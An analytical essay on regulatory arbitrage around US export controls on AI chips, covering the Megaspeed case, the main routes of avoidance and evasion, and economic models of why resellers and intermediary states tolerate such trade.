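# Regulatory arbitrage across jurisdictions and the design of controls that resist it

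## What jurisdictional controls are and how they are avoided

US rules bar Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, from selling its most advanced products to buyers in China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, has sold Chinese companies computing power from Nvidia chips in data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect that Megaspeed also sent chips to China, which would break US law, but they have not proved it.

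The rule that Nvidia faces is a jurisdictional control, meaning a legal restriction whose force depends on a place, a nationality, an owner or the origin of a technology. People outside the reach of such a restriction may do what it forbids. Regulatory arbitrage is the practice of arranging a transaction through a jurisdiction or legal form where the restriction is weaker. The name comes from finance, where an arbitrageur buys a thing in one market and sells it for more in another. Regulatory arbitrage is likewise profitable as long as the detour costs less than the restriction does. Shipowners practise it when they register vessels in states with lighter rules, and multinational companies do so when they book their profits where taxes are low. The gain can be large in AI chips because the strongest AI models need great numbers of them and the US government has tried to make them scarce in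 China to preserve its lead.

Much regulatory arbitrage is lawful, whereas evasion means getting round a control by breaking the law, for example by making a false statement about who will use the goods. In the Megaspeed case, renting out chips in Malaysia looked to many people like a legal business, but shipping them to China with false papers would be a crime. Singapore's government has confirmed that it investigated the company over "potential false declarations" about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia. According to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), Megaspeed says it takes export law seriously and has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips.

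Lawyers disagree about many of the cases that fall between avoidance and evasion. The legal scholar Leo Katz uses "avoision", a blend of the two words, for conduct that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its evident purpose. Chip rental is a fair example. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman who introduced a bill in 2025 to bring remote access under US export law, told Congress that the existing "physical export controls" did not apply to it. When the US government restricted the practice in November 2026, it also took positions on the legal status of data centers that had served Chinese companies before that date. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls those positions "significant but contestable" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company that rented chips to a Chinese customer in 2025 may therefore wait years to learn whether it broke the law.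 The distinction also matters to regulators, because investigators and fines can deter evasion, but only a new rule can stop avoidance.

### How an export control works

The US controls on chips are part of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. An exporter has to establish what the item is, which country it is going to, who will use it there and for what purpose. Each entry on the control list has a code and a technical description; code 3A090 covers advanced AI chips and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The regulations also sort destination countries into groups, including D:5, which contains China and the other countries under a US arms embargo. The end user and the end use can each trigger a control on their own, so a product that looks harmless may still need permission if it is going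 to a missile program or a supercomputer.

Permission is a licence from BIS for the particular transaction. Most ordinary goods do not need one. When a licence is required, the chance of getting it depends heavily on the policy under which BIS reviews the application. Under a "presumption of denial", the exporter should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case" review leaves the result open.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule that reopened some sales to China, contains all of these elements. It covers chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 or weaker that are going to China or Macau, and the chips must ship from the United States. Exporters may send China no more than half as many units of a product as they have shipped to customers for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must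 test samples from each shipment. The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list any remote users who are located in, or have a parent company in, any of eight countries, including Russia and Iran.

Under the rule, a company in Shanghai that applies for H200s gets case-by-case review, but BIS still presumes denial if the same chips are going to that company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur, or if someone abroad who already has them wants to send them to China. This seems to treat mainland China more leniently than Malaysia. The likely reason is that US officials can count and test what leaves the United States directly, but see far less of what moves between other countries.

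This last kind of shipment, from one foreign country to another, is called a re-export, and US law still regulates it after the goods have left the United States. Malaysia's trade ministry said in November 2026 that it was working with customs to find out whether any re-exports had taken place there. AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reports that the question was whether chips imported by Megaspeed's Malaysian unit had gone on to other countries.

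The Entity List names foreign companies and other parties that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regards as a threat to US security or foreign policy. The consequences are usually severe. Under BIS's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), for example, exporters need a licence to send the newly listed parties anything covered by BIS's export regulations, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reported that Megaspeed joined the list on 23 November 2026.

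The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US control to foreign-made goods whose producers used certain US technology, such as design software or chipmaking machines. It applies even if the goods never enter the United States. A control on American exports alone would miss Nvidia's best chips, which are made in Taiwan. In October 2023, BIS listed two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, thirteen entities in all. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that foundries (factories that make chips to other firms' designs) then needed a BIS licence to send chips to any of them.

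For AI chips the technical description on the control list comes down largely to a number called total processing performance, or TPP. It is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers on which it operates. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying speed by bit length gives the same TPP. The January 2026 rule admits chips with a TPP below 21,000, and the H200 is well below that limit. Regulators can also add up the TPP of many chips to measure a whole data center. The November 2026 rule on remote access sets a limit of 12,000,000, which is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s.

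### Four routes around the control

An exporter's answers about the item, destination and user can all change while the same customer still gets the computing power. Redesigning the chip changes the item, shipping it through a third country changes the destination on the form, and buying it through an affiliate changes the name of the buyer. Remote access can leave all of the answers unchanged, because the chip stays where the exporter said it would.

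**Redesign.** Companies can redesign a product to fall just below a numerical threshold. The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its restricted A100 with about the same computing power but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes a second. BIS dropped connection speed from the test a year later, and Nvidia responded with another chip for China, the H20, which had much less computing power but fast memory. Both redesigns were open and legal. They required some engineering work from Nvidia and gave its customers somewhat lower performance, and each set BIS back by about a year. The January 2026 rule appears to reflect this experience. It limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP, and it requires applicants to explain any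 change in a chip's specifications since its launch.

**Shipment through a third country.** The exporter sells the chip to a buyer in a country for which it needs no licence, or has one, and that buyer or a later one sends it to China. Moving a controlled item away from its declared destination or user is called diversion. The second shipment is a re-export that needs an American licence, so whoever makes it without one is evading the control. But the original exporter may no longer be involved by then, and customs officers in the intermediary country enforce their own country's law and have no general duty to enforce American law. Resellers can lengthen the chain until the first seller has accurate papers and no idea where the goods went. BIS now treats some countries as risky in themselves, and in November 2026 it added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,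 Thailand and Brazil.

**Purchase through an affiliate.** A Chinese company can set up or buy a subsidiary abroad and have it place the order. BIS addressed the simplest form of this in November 2023, when it began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company itself is. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 saying that the requirement still applied, which suggests that at least some exporters had come to doubt it.

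The Entity List has a similar weakness, because a company with a new name is not on it. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, citing a risk of diversion to Huawei, it had to name each group company separately, including several in Chinese cities and Sophgo Technologies Pte. Ltd. in Singapore. BIS tried a general remedy in September 2025, a rule to extend many listings automatically to companies at least half owned by listed firms, but suspended it that November for a year (Federal Register, 2025). An ownership test also does not cover a company that has Chinese customers but no Chinese owners.

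**Remote access.** A customer can rent chips over a network without possessing them. For training an AI model, this is nearly as good as ownership, since the customer can send in the data, run the computation and take away the finished model without any chip crossing a border. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes a loophole through which Chinese companies could still use advanced chips despite the limits on physical sales. However, the data center's owner can cut off a renter's service, and a government with authority over the building can in principle find out who is using it. Smuggled chips in a Chinese warehouse carry neither risk, so a regulator forced to choose might prefer rental to smuggling. Even so, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*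 (2026) gives the new rule's aim as bringing remote access further into line with the controls on physical shipment.

In practice the routes combine, as when a subsidiary buys chips that a reseller brought through a third country and then rents out the capacity it does not need. Controlling one route also makes the others more valuable, so counting the chips that no longer travel by a closed route overstates what the closure achieved.

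### The US controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has repeatedly tightened and loosened its chip rules. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) summarises and amends the first rules, which covered chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment to make them. The widest rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, also controlled the weights of certain advanced AI models (the numbers that a model learns in training), according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. BIS gave up enforcing the rule within months, after protests from industry and allied governments. Morrison Foerster see a clear long-term trend towards tighter control, which has advanced "in fits and starts".

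| Date | Change | Route affected |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment going to China | Direct sale |
| October 2023 | BIS revises the chip thresholds and covers companies abroad with a Chinese headquarters or parent | Redesign; affiliates |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing for chips, with countries in tiers | Third countries |
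| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Third countries, open again |
| August 2025 | The Commerce Department begins to license sales of Nvidia's H20 to China | Direct sale, partly open |
| January 2026 | BIS moves H200-class chips for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review | Direct sale, wider open |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts large-scale remote access, adds licences for five countries and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule | Remote access; third countries |

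The rule on remote access came four years after the first of these rules, although cloud computing was already a mature business in 2022. The delay may have been due to slow drafting or lobbying, in which case a more alert agency would have done better. But traders might have found another route whatever BIS had written, because a control that makes chips scarce in China raises the price Chinese buyers will pay, and with it the reward for any firm or government willing to act as an intermediary. One question, then, is whether evasion persists because of flaws in particular rules or as the predictable result of separating two economies that both want to trade. Another is how to design a control that still holds when the regulator can't count on the buyer, the seller or the state between them to comply willingly.

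## Models of why firms and intermediary states evade controls

Economists have treated lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice since the 1960s, and their model fits a trader in restricted chips quite well. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from using the same time and money elsewhere. Offenders need no unusual motives; they break the law because "their benefits and costs differ" from other people's. The number of offences depends on the chance of conviction, the size of the punishment and what the offender could earn honestly. Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the approach to income tax in 1972, treating undeclared income as a gamble whose size the taxpayer chooses. Ehrlich (1996), in *Crime, Punishment, and the Market for Offenses*, traces the economic analysis of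 crime back to William Paley, who in 1785 analysed why the probability and severity of sanctions differ from crime to crime.

### A reseller's calculation

Suppose a reseller can buy a chip for P and sell it in the restricted country for P + m, where m is the markup. Getting it there costs c, which covers freight, false papers and commissions. There is a chance p that the authorities catch the deal, in which case she loses the chip, never collects the markup and pays a penalty F. Her expected profit on each chip is

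(1 − p)m − c − p(P + F).

Say the chip costs $30,000, the markup is $15,000, the route costs $3,000 and the penalty is $60,000. These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates. If the authorities catch one deal in ten, she can expect

0.90 × 15,000 − 3,000 − 0.10 × 90,000 = $1,500

on each chip. If they catch 15% of deals, the same sum gives

0.85 × 15,000 − 3,000 − 0.15 × 90,000 = −$3,750.

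With these figures the trade stops paying once the chance of loss passes about 11.4%.

A regulator might conclude that a few more inspectors would end the smuggling. But the markup is a price, and prices move. Setting expected profit to zero and solving for m gives the lowest markup at which the reseller will still take the risk:

m* = (c + p(P + F)) / (1 − p).

This break-even markup rises from about $13,300 when the chance of loss is 10% to about $19,400 when it is 15%. If Chinese buyers will pay the higher markup, the reseller resumes selling.

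The formula also helps to compare detection with punishment. Raising the chance of loss by half, from 10% to 15%, cuts her expected profit by $5,250. Raising the penalty by half, to $90,000, cuts it by only $3,000, because she also loses the chip and the markup if caught, and a larger fine doesn't increase those losses. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size, and he adds that none of the prominent theories explained it. The loss of the chip and the markup is one reason it would hold, at least for smuggled goods.

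A penalty also matters only if somebody can collect it. A reseller who works through a shell company with no assets can abandon the company when the fine arrives, losing the chip and little else. If F is zero and the markup stays at its original level, smuggling is profitable until the chance of loss reaches about 27%. The table gives the break-even markup for both kinds of reseller.

| Chance of loss | Break-even markup if the state collects the $60,000 | Break-even markup if it collects nothing |
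|---|---|---|
| 10% | $13,300 | $6,700 |
| 15% | $19,400 | $8,800 |
| 30% | $42,900 | $17,100 |
| 50% | $96,000 | $36,000 |

### Enforcement as a tax on the buyer

When the authorities raise the chance of loss from 10% to 15%, the lowest price at which a solvent reseller will deliver rises 14%, from about $43,300 to about $49,400. The buyer pays this higher price, which in effect covers the smuggler's expected fines. Enforcement of this kind works like a tax on the chip, and its effect on quantity depends on the elasticity of demand, meaning how strongly buyers cut purchases when the price rises. The 14% increase reduces purchases by about 6% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by about 23% if it is 2.

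Nobody knows the figure for Chinese AI companies precisely. A company racing to train a large model, with money but few good substitutes for Nvidia's chips, would probably accept a large price increase. Better Chinese chips would make it more sensitive to the price of smuggled ones. A tax of this sort may still be worth having, since Chinese laboratories can't spend the money that goes to markups on computing, but it does not make chips as scarce as a legislator might expect a ban to.

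This analysis assumes that any number of resellers can operate at the same cost and risk, so supply expands once the price covers the break-even markup. Enforcement achieves much more where supply is inelastic, meaning that a higher price attracts few extra goods. Supply would be inelastic if only a handful of distributors could obtain large servers, or if the chance of loss rose steeply with order size. The table shows how quickly the required markup grows when p is already high. A ring that faces a 10% risk moving a hundred chips a month, but a 50% risk moving a thousand, will stay small almost regardless of price. A regulator who wants to limit quantity should therefore look for stages of the trade where large volumes make smuggling easier to detect. Seizures spread evenly over many small traders may do little except raise the price.

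The model simplifies by assuming that the reseller knows p, is risk-neutral and has no regard for the law itself. It also leaves out the lawful business that large companies could lose, which makes the effective F enormous for Nvidia and very small for a company registered last month. Small, disposable firms should therefore carry most of the illegal trade. The model would be missing something important if established companies were just as willing to smuggle, if smuggling continued at the same volume after the price in China fell below the cost of delivery, or if traders passed up large, safe profits year after year.

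### Why a government may go easy on its own firms

Governments choose the values of p and F, within limits. *Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?*, a study of US penalties and trade with sanctioned states, starts from the premise that a government can use penalties to change the risks its firms see in such trade. It also calls the link between the economic cost of sanctions to the target and their success one of the strongest empirical findings in the field. One might therefore expect a government that imposes sanctions (the sender, in this literature) to enforce them as hard as it can.

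In Becker's model, a government that wants to minimise the total of harm and enforcement costs has to decide "how many offenses should be permitted". The number is rarely zero, because police and courts cost money.

*When Are Sanctions Effective?* (Bapat and Kwon 2014) adds a reason specific to sanctions. In its game-theoretic model, the sender's firms compete with foreign firms for the target's market. If the sender enforces its own law, its firms lose business there and become less competitive, so it often has an incentive to let violations pass. Bapat and Kwon conclude that sanctions are most likely to succeed when the sender's firms hold a moderate share of the target's market. A plausible explanation is that if American firms supply very little of the market, their departure does the target little harm, whereas if they supply nearly all of it, enforcement would hurt the target badly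 but also hand a very valuable market to foreign rivals, and the companies concerned will complain to officials in Washington.

Bapat and Kwon also find that senders are likely to impose sanctions only when conditions do not favour success. This may be because targets give in to threats that are likely to work, so only the harder cases lead to sanctions. If so, looking only at imposed sanctions makes sanctions seem less effective than they are. They tested the model's implications on a data set of both threatened and imposed sanctions, which at least allows for cases that ended at the threat.

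US policy towards Nvidia seems to fit part of Bapat and Kwon's model. The Commerce Department restricted the company's best chips and has since reopened some sales to China. Relaxing a rule in public is different from failing to enforce it, and officials may have had other motives. Still, the pressure in the model is the fear that a foreign competitor will take over an abandoned market. Evidence that the US enforced its rules as strictly where American firms had most to lose as where they had nothing at stake would count heavily against the model. So would a run of successes in markets that the sender's firms dominated, provided the sender had actually made those firms leave.

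### What an intermediary state weighs

The reseller also needs a place to work from, and its government decides how hard to look. Let T be the state's income from transit trade, V the value it puts on good relations with the target, and E what it would have to spend on policing the trade. On the other side stands L, the loss if the sender cuts off the state's own access to chips, markets or banks, and q, the chance that the sender will do so. The state gains by tolerating the trade if

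T + V + E > qL.

A country that earns $300 million a year from transit and values its relations with the target at another $100 million, but would lose $20 billion a year without access to the US market, should start to enforce once q exceeds 2%, even before counting the cost of policing. On these invented figures a small risk of American action is enough. The difficulty is that cutting off a large trading partner would hurt the United States too, and the intermediary knows this. It may reasonably put q well below 2%. (Models of hegemonic coercion, in which the dominant state chooses its threats with such costs in mind, deal with that part of the problem.)

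A government can also take a position between enforcement and open tolerance by voicing support for sanctions while letting its own firms go on trading. This lowers q while barely reducing T. *The Geometry of Inconvenience and Perverse Equilibria in Trade Networks* (Coopman, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) cites US sanctions on Iran and South Africa as cases where intermediary governments did this.

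Bryan Early's *Busted Sanctions* (2015) provides the fullest evidence on which of these terms matters most. It distinguishes two kinds of sanctions-busting, in which a third state undermines sanctions through its dealings with the target. The first is trade, driven by T. Private firms deal with the target for profit, and their governments protect the business or leave it alone. The second is aid, which governments driven by V pay for because they want the sanctions to fail, as the Soviet Union did for Cuba.

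Since trade earns money and aid costs it, Early expects a government to give large amounts of aid only when it has a strong political motive, has the resources and cannot achieve the same result through trade. The Soviet Union, Venezuela and Cold War China met all three conditions when they supported Cuba. After the Cold War, China gave Cuba aid while also trading with it on a large scale, so it did not meet the third condition. Early revised his theory slightly to allow for governments that do both.

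Early's *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Cato Unbound, 2014) summarises his study of 96 episodes of US sanctions between 1950 and 2002. In a year when the target had the support of a single trade-based sanctions buster, US sanctions were 30% less likely to succeed and Washington was 7% more likely to give up. A modest rise in the target's foreign aid, of about $230 million, was associated with a chance of success around 9% lower. These are correlations across very different disputes. Traders are also drawn to large, rich targets, which may be harder to coerce for other reasons, so the true effect of one intermediary could be smaller. Success here generally means that the target gave in to a demand, whereas the chip controls are meant to keep a capability from China whether or not its government concedes anything, so the number of chips that get through matters more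 than any change of policy in Beijing.

Early finds that intermediaries that bust sanctions through trade tend to be large, open economies that lie near the target and already trade with it. Commercial opportunity explains their behavior better than hostility to the United States does. *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies*, his earlier article on 77 cases from 1950 to 1990, reached a similar result when it compared a commercial explanation with one based on rivalry between states. Both studies also find, surprisingly, that the sender's close allies are more likely than other countries to undermine its sanctions.

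Early's main example is the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Dubai had served as a trading post for Iran since the first US sanctions in 1979, and the trade accelerated after the UAE became a military ally of the United States in 1994. Early attributes this to the political cover an alliance gives. The United States is reluctant to punish an ally whose bases or cooperation it needs, which makes q small, while the trade remains just as profitable.

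According to *Do US Military Deployments Reduce Sanctions Busting*, larger and longer deployments of US troops reduce sanctions-busting trade, but only in countries with a formal defence pact. A pact alone may therefore protect a country from punishment for such trade, while adding a large garrison gives it more to lose. That would make Singapore, Japan and the Gulf states quite different cases, even though American officials call all of them partners.

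Traders can switch to a new intermediary quickly, as Iran's gold trade in 2012 shows. That spring the European Union cut Iran off from SWIFT, the network that most banks use for international payments. Turkey was paying for Iranian gas in lira, which stayed in Turkish banks. The Iranians used the lira to buy gold, which the sanctions did not cover, and Turkish gold exports to Iran reached $1.8 billion in July. When the press noticed, the traders began sending the gold through the UAE. Turkey's gold exports to the UAE rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August, much of it in the hand luggage of passengers flying to Dubai. Each courier could legally bring in 50 kilograms. About 200 ships a day left for Iran, so the last leg was fairly easy.

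The United States then passed sanctions on dealers in precious metals, and Turkey's part in the scheme shrank. According to Early, US measures began to curb the Iranian trade in the UAE and elsewhere from 2006 onwards, after a quarter of a century, which suggests that q can rise far enough to change behaviour. He is still pessimistic overall, because a target that loses one intermediary often has others to turn to.

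Early's theory would fail if the main trade-based sanctions busters turned out to be distant countries with closed economies and strong grievances against Washington. The simpler inequality would be in doubt if a state earned a lot from transit, faced no credible threat and still enforced the sender's law. One or two such states might be acting on principle, but many would mean that the inequality omits something, such as a government's own interest in keeping the goods from the target.

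### Why closing one haven at a time is expensive

Research on tax policy gives the best-developed answer to what happens to Early's other waiting intermediaries when a sender persuades one of them to stop. *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad 2010) models a high-tax country and two havens that compete for its residents' money. Some capital never leaves home. Some would move only to one particular haven, perhaps because its owners speak the language or know the law. The rest goes wherever the fee is lowest. The high-tax country can first pay havens to shut down, either one after the other or through a joint offer that takes effect only if both accept. It then sets its tax, and the havens set their fees after that.

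In an example, residents own $100 million, of which $50 million stays at home, $20 million will go only to haven A, $10 million will go only to haven B, and $20 million goes to whichever haven charges less. The highest possible tax is 30% of the capital, and no haven can charge more than the tax it helps people avoid.

With both havens open, A can always collect 30% of its loyal $20 million, which is $6 million. It will never charge less than 15%, because even if it won all the footloose money it would earn no more than $6 million. B can therefore charge just under 15%, attract $30 million and earn about $4.5 million. In equilibrium the havens vary their fees at random so that neither can predict the other's, but on average A still earns $6 million and B $4.5 million. A joint offer therefore has to pay them a total of $10.5 million.

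Suppose instead that the country approaches A first. A accepts $6 million and closes. B now has no competitor, so it can hold out for the full 30% of its $30 million of potential business, or $9 million, which brings the total to $15 million. Starting with B costs even more. B accepts $4.5 million, but A then has no competitor for its $40 million of potential business and asks for $12 million, which brings the total to $16.5 million.

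If the country values a dollar of tax revenue as much as two dollars in private hands, it would pay at most $12.75 million to be rid of both havens. That amount lies between these totals, so the country would accept the joint deal and refuse the sequential one. Elsayyad and Konrad prove that whenever a country values revenue enough to want a high tax, a joint closure is worth its price and a sequential closure is not. The extreme case is two havens with no loyal customers. Competition drives their profits to zero, so a joint offer costs nothing, but once one haven has closed, the country has to pay the other its full monopoly income.

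Stopping halfway is the worst outcome in the model. If the country closes only A, it pays $6 million and recovers $6 million in tax from A's former clients. But its residents now pay B $9 million in fees, up from $4.5 million, so the country is $4.5 million poorer than if it had done nothing. Early successes in such a campaign are a poor guide to how it will end, because each one makes the remaining havens richer and harder to persuade. Elsayyad and Konrad advise a government that must close havens one at a time to start with the most successful. They note that the OECD, the group of mostly rich countries that led the campaign, had signed most of its agreements with smaller havens.

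With chips, as with taxes, the last intermediary should be the hardest to close, because it inherits the customers of all the others and its T grows accordingly. The loss from stopping halfway carries over less readily. In the tax model, the high-tax country's own residents pay the havens' fees. When a reseller in the last open country doubles his margin on a smuggled chip, a Chinese buyer pays, so the US government has no reason to object and may even count the higher price as a success. Closing only some of the routes is therefore more defensible for export controls than for taxes, as long as nobody expects the remaining countries to follow out of goodwill.

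Elsayyad and Konrad acknowledge that modelling a payment rather than a threat is also a simplification, and point out that threats are costly to carry out too. A joint offer also requires a sender that can bind itself to pay everyone or no one, and havens that trust it. Both havens may refuse a good offer because each expects the other to refuse. In the model, a small payment to any haven that accepts alone prevents this. The BIS rule of November 2026 resembles a joint closure in its timing, since it added licence requirements for five countries at once, but it offered no compensation and left other countries open.

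One can test the model by looking at fees. When a haven or transit country closes, those that remain should charge more, and their governments should become harder to persuade to close. If margins stayed flat after a series of closures, or if the last countries to settle did so on easier terms than the first, competition between havens would not be having the effect that Elsayyad and Konrad attribute to it. Rising margins alone would be weaker evidence for the model, since tighter enforcement also raises them, as in the reseller's calculation.

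A later model, Konrad and Stolper's *Coordination and the Fight Against Tax Havens*, explains why competition among havens doesn't eliminate their profits. Investors want a haven that will withstand international pressure. A haven can afford to do so if it has enough revenue, which depends on how many other investors have come. Some havens thus grow large because investors expect them to last, while others never attract anyone. If the model applies to chips, the trade would gather in a few hubs, and a sender could sometimes close a hub by convincing its customers that it is about to close. Konrad and Stolper also identify a trade-off between fighting havens and keeping taxes high. Export controls face a similar trade-off, because a stricter control also gives the hub more money with which to resist.

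### When many intermediaries trade with both sides

Elsayyad and Konrad model only two havens, and money moves directly between them and home. Coopman and colleagues model larger networks in which trade costs can differ between each pair of countries. They build on a standard model of international trade with imperfect competition, in which each country makes its own varieties of a good and workers cannot move. A number between 0 and 1 describes how freely any two countries trade. If it is 0.8, then 80% of what leaves one country arrives in the other, and the rest is lost to freight, tariffs and delay. Earlier work had shown that wages and prices settle into a single equilibrium for three countries, and the same holds for four.

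With five or more countries the guarantee can fail, and sanctions are one possible cause. The sender and the target do not trade with each other, but both trade with the intermediaries, who trade little among themselves. Coopman and colleagues call each of these two groups an "anti-bloc" because its members trade mainly with the other group. In such a network the model can have three equilibria, and in the lopsided ones one group can end up with nearly all the income. They call these equilibria "perverse" and associate them with rent-seeking, in which people gain by extracting money from others at the expense of general welfare. The problem can arise with three or more intermediaries when there is one sender and one target, or with just two when several states join the sanctions.

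The number of intermediaries also affects what diplomacy can achieve. In simulations, Coopman and colleagues removed one state at a time from a network with four countries on one side and two on the other. Removing a country from the group of two restored the guarantee of a single equilibrium, but removing one from the group of four did not. They infer that where there are many sanctions busters, persuading one of them to stop will have very little effect on the sanctions. Elsayyad and Konrad reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. In their model, the obstacle is the extra profit earned by the havens that stay open.

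The two models, however, lead to different policy advice. Elsayyad and Konrad favour dealing with all havens together. Coopman and colleagues warn that secondary sanctions, penalties on third countries for dealing with the target, may backfire if they isolate the intermediaries from one another and from the world economy. They prefer giving potential sanctions busters better trading options, including with each other.

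There is reason to be cautious about this advice. For the six-country network with three on each side, the condition that guarantees perverse equilibria is

ε > (1 + 2t)(1 + t) / ((2t − 1)(1 − t)),

where t is the freedom of trade between the groups, here between one half and one, and ε equals σ/(σ − 1). The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers switch between varieties when their prices change. Even at the most favourable value of t, about 0.71, ε has to be at least 34, which means that σ must lie below about 1.03. Estimates for traded goods are usually several times larger. The theorem establishes that such equilibria are possible, and it is weak evidence that they occur in any actual sanctions regime.

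The network model also includes nothing specific to smuggling, such as inspectors, fines or goods that a government particularly wants to stop. Its clearest prediction is that intermediaries who trade freely with one another earn smaller rents than isolated ones. Singapore and Malaysia are a natural test, because goods move easily between them and the servers in the Megaspeed investigation passed through one to the other. If resellers there earned margins as large as those in poorly connected transit countries, at a similar risk of getting caught, the prediction would be wrong. Even if their margins were smaller, a regulator might prefer the isolated countries, because easy trade between intermediaries also gives smugglers more ways to hide where a shipment went.

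## Whether evasion is an equilibrium response to the cost of decoupling

Resellers, transit states and tax havens each have their own reasons for helping people evade controls. A stronger claim, which connects these reasons, is that evasion is the equilibrium result of decoupling, the deliberate reduction of trade and technology links between rival economies. In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing course alone.

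Evading AI chip controls is each party's best response to what the others are doing if three conditions hold. Chinese buyers must lose more by going without a restricted chip than a smuggler charges to bring it in. Some resellers must expect a profit after seizures and fines. At least one well-placed government must gain more by tolerating the trade than it risks in American retaliation. Appeals to comply then change very little, because a reseller who stops out of conscience loses her income and her customers buy from someone else. The trade can continue even if most distributors are honest, as long as the few who are not can get enough chips.

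One can roughly estimate what a Chinese buyer loses by using Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing hardware, puts the price of Nvidia's B300 at about $40,000 and assumes about $20,000 for Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950DT, which has no authoritative price. The B300 is 6.75 times as fast on 4-bit numbers. A buyer would have to spend $135,000 on Huawei chips to match that speed, so he should be willing to pay a smuggler a markup of up to $95,000 for a B300. At that markup, and with the freight cost and fine from the earlier example, the reseller would make money even if she lost 47% of her shipments.

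The answer is different if the buyer mainly needs memory bandwidth, as is often the case for inference (running a finished model). Two 950DTs match the bandwidth of a B300 for the same $40,000, so the buyer has no reason to pay a smuggler anything. This is consistent with Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*, which describes Chinese chips as now competitive for inference but not for training, and smuggling as still rampant.

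These sums leave out Huawei's weaker software and the shortage of 950DTs, both of which raise what a buyer would pay for Nvidia chips. Huawei's prices may lower it. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* reports that Huawei expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue this year, which is $8,000 per chip if it makes the 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects. At that price, the ceiling on the markup for speed falls from $95,000 to $14,000, about what the reseller needs to break even at a 10% chance of loss. So the claim is plausible for training and much weaker for inference, and it could fail for both if Huawei had enough cheap chips to sell.

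### Where a dominant state's power comes from

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) gives the most developed account of why states respond to economic pressure by decoupling. Its model has many small countries and one hegemon, a state that can cut foreigners off from something they need. In the main example, finance, banks in each small country can use American payment services, a domestic alternative or a mixture. Both systems become more useful as more banks adopt them, but the domestic one benefits only from adoption at home, while the American one benefits from adoption everywhere.

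Each government begins by setting taxes, subsidies and restrictions for its own banks. The United States then makes every foreign bank an offer: do what we ask, or lose access. A bank accepts if

V − T ≥ V°,

where V is its profit with access to the American system, T is the cost of what the United States demands, and V° is its profit with the domestic system alone. The hegemon's power is the gap V − V°. If V is 100 and V° is 40, the United States can make demands that cost the bank up to 60. If the domestic system improves until V° is 70, it can demand only 30.

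The United States therefore wants foreign banks to depend on its system and neglect their own, while a foreign government wants the reverse. The government expects the United States to take everything above V°, leaving its banks with only V°, and every transaction that goes through the American system makes the domestic one a little less useful. In this simple version, the government's best policy is to ban the American service and subsidise the domestic one. When all governments do this, the world loses the benefits of a shared system, and every country ends up worse off than if there were neither coercion nor defences against it. Each government ignores the users its ban takes away from everyone else. Clayton and colleagues regard complete separation as an extreme case, and their general version predicts only a tendency in that direction.

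In the model, fear of coercion explains the government's ban but not its subsidy. The government would subsidise the domestic system at the same rate if there were no hegemon, because a bigger domestic system serves domestic users better, so a subsidy alone is not evidence that a government fears coercion. This is useful for interpreting Chinese policy, where industrial subsidies are much older than the chip controls.

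A hegemon can keep more power by credibly limiting its demands on other countries than by demanding more, because they then have less reason to leave.

Power also rises very steeply as the hegemon approaches control of the whole supply. When it withdraws its share ω of a country's imports of some input, the price of the imported bundle rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1)),

where σ is again the elasticity of substitution, here between suppliers. Clayton and colleagues use 1.78 for finance, where switching is hard, and 6 for goods, where it is easier. Their formula gives these increases:

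| Share the hegemon controls | Price multiplies by, in finance | Price multiplies by, in goods |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.15 |
| 80% | 7.9 | 1.4 |
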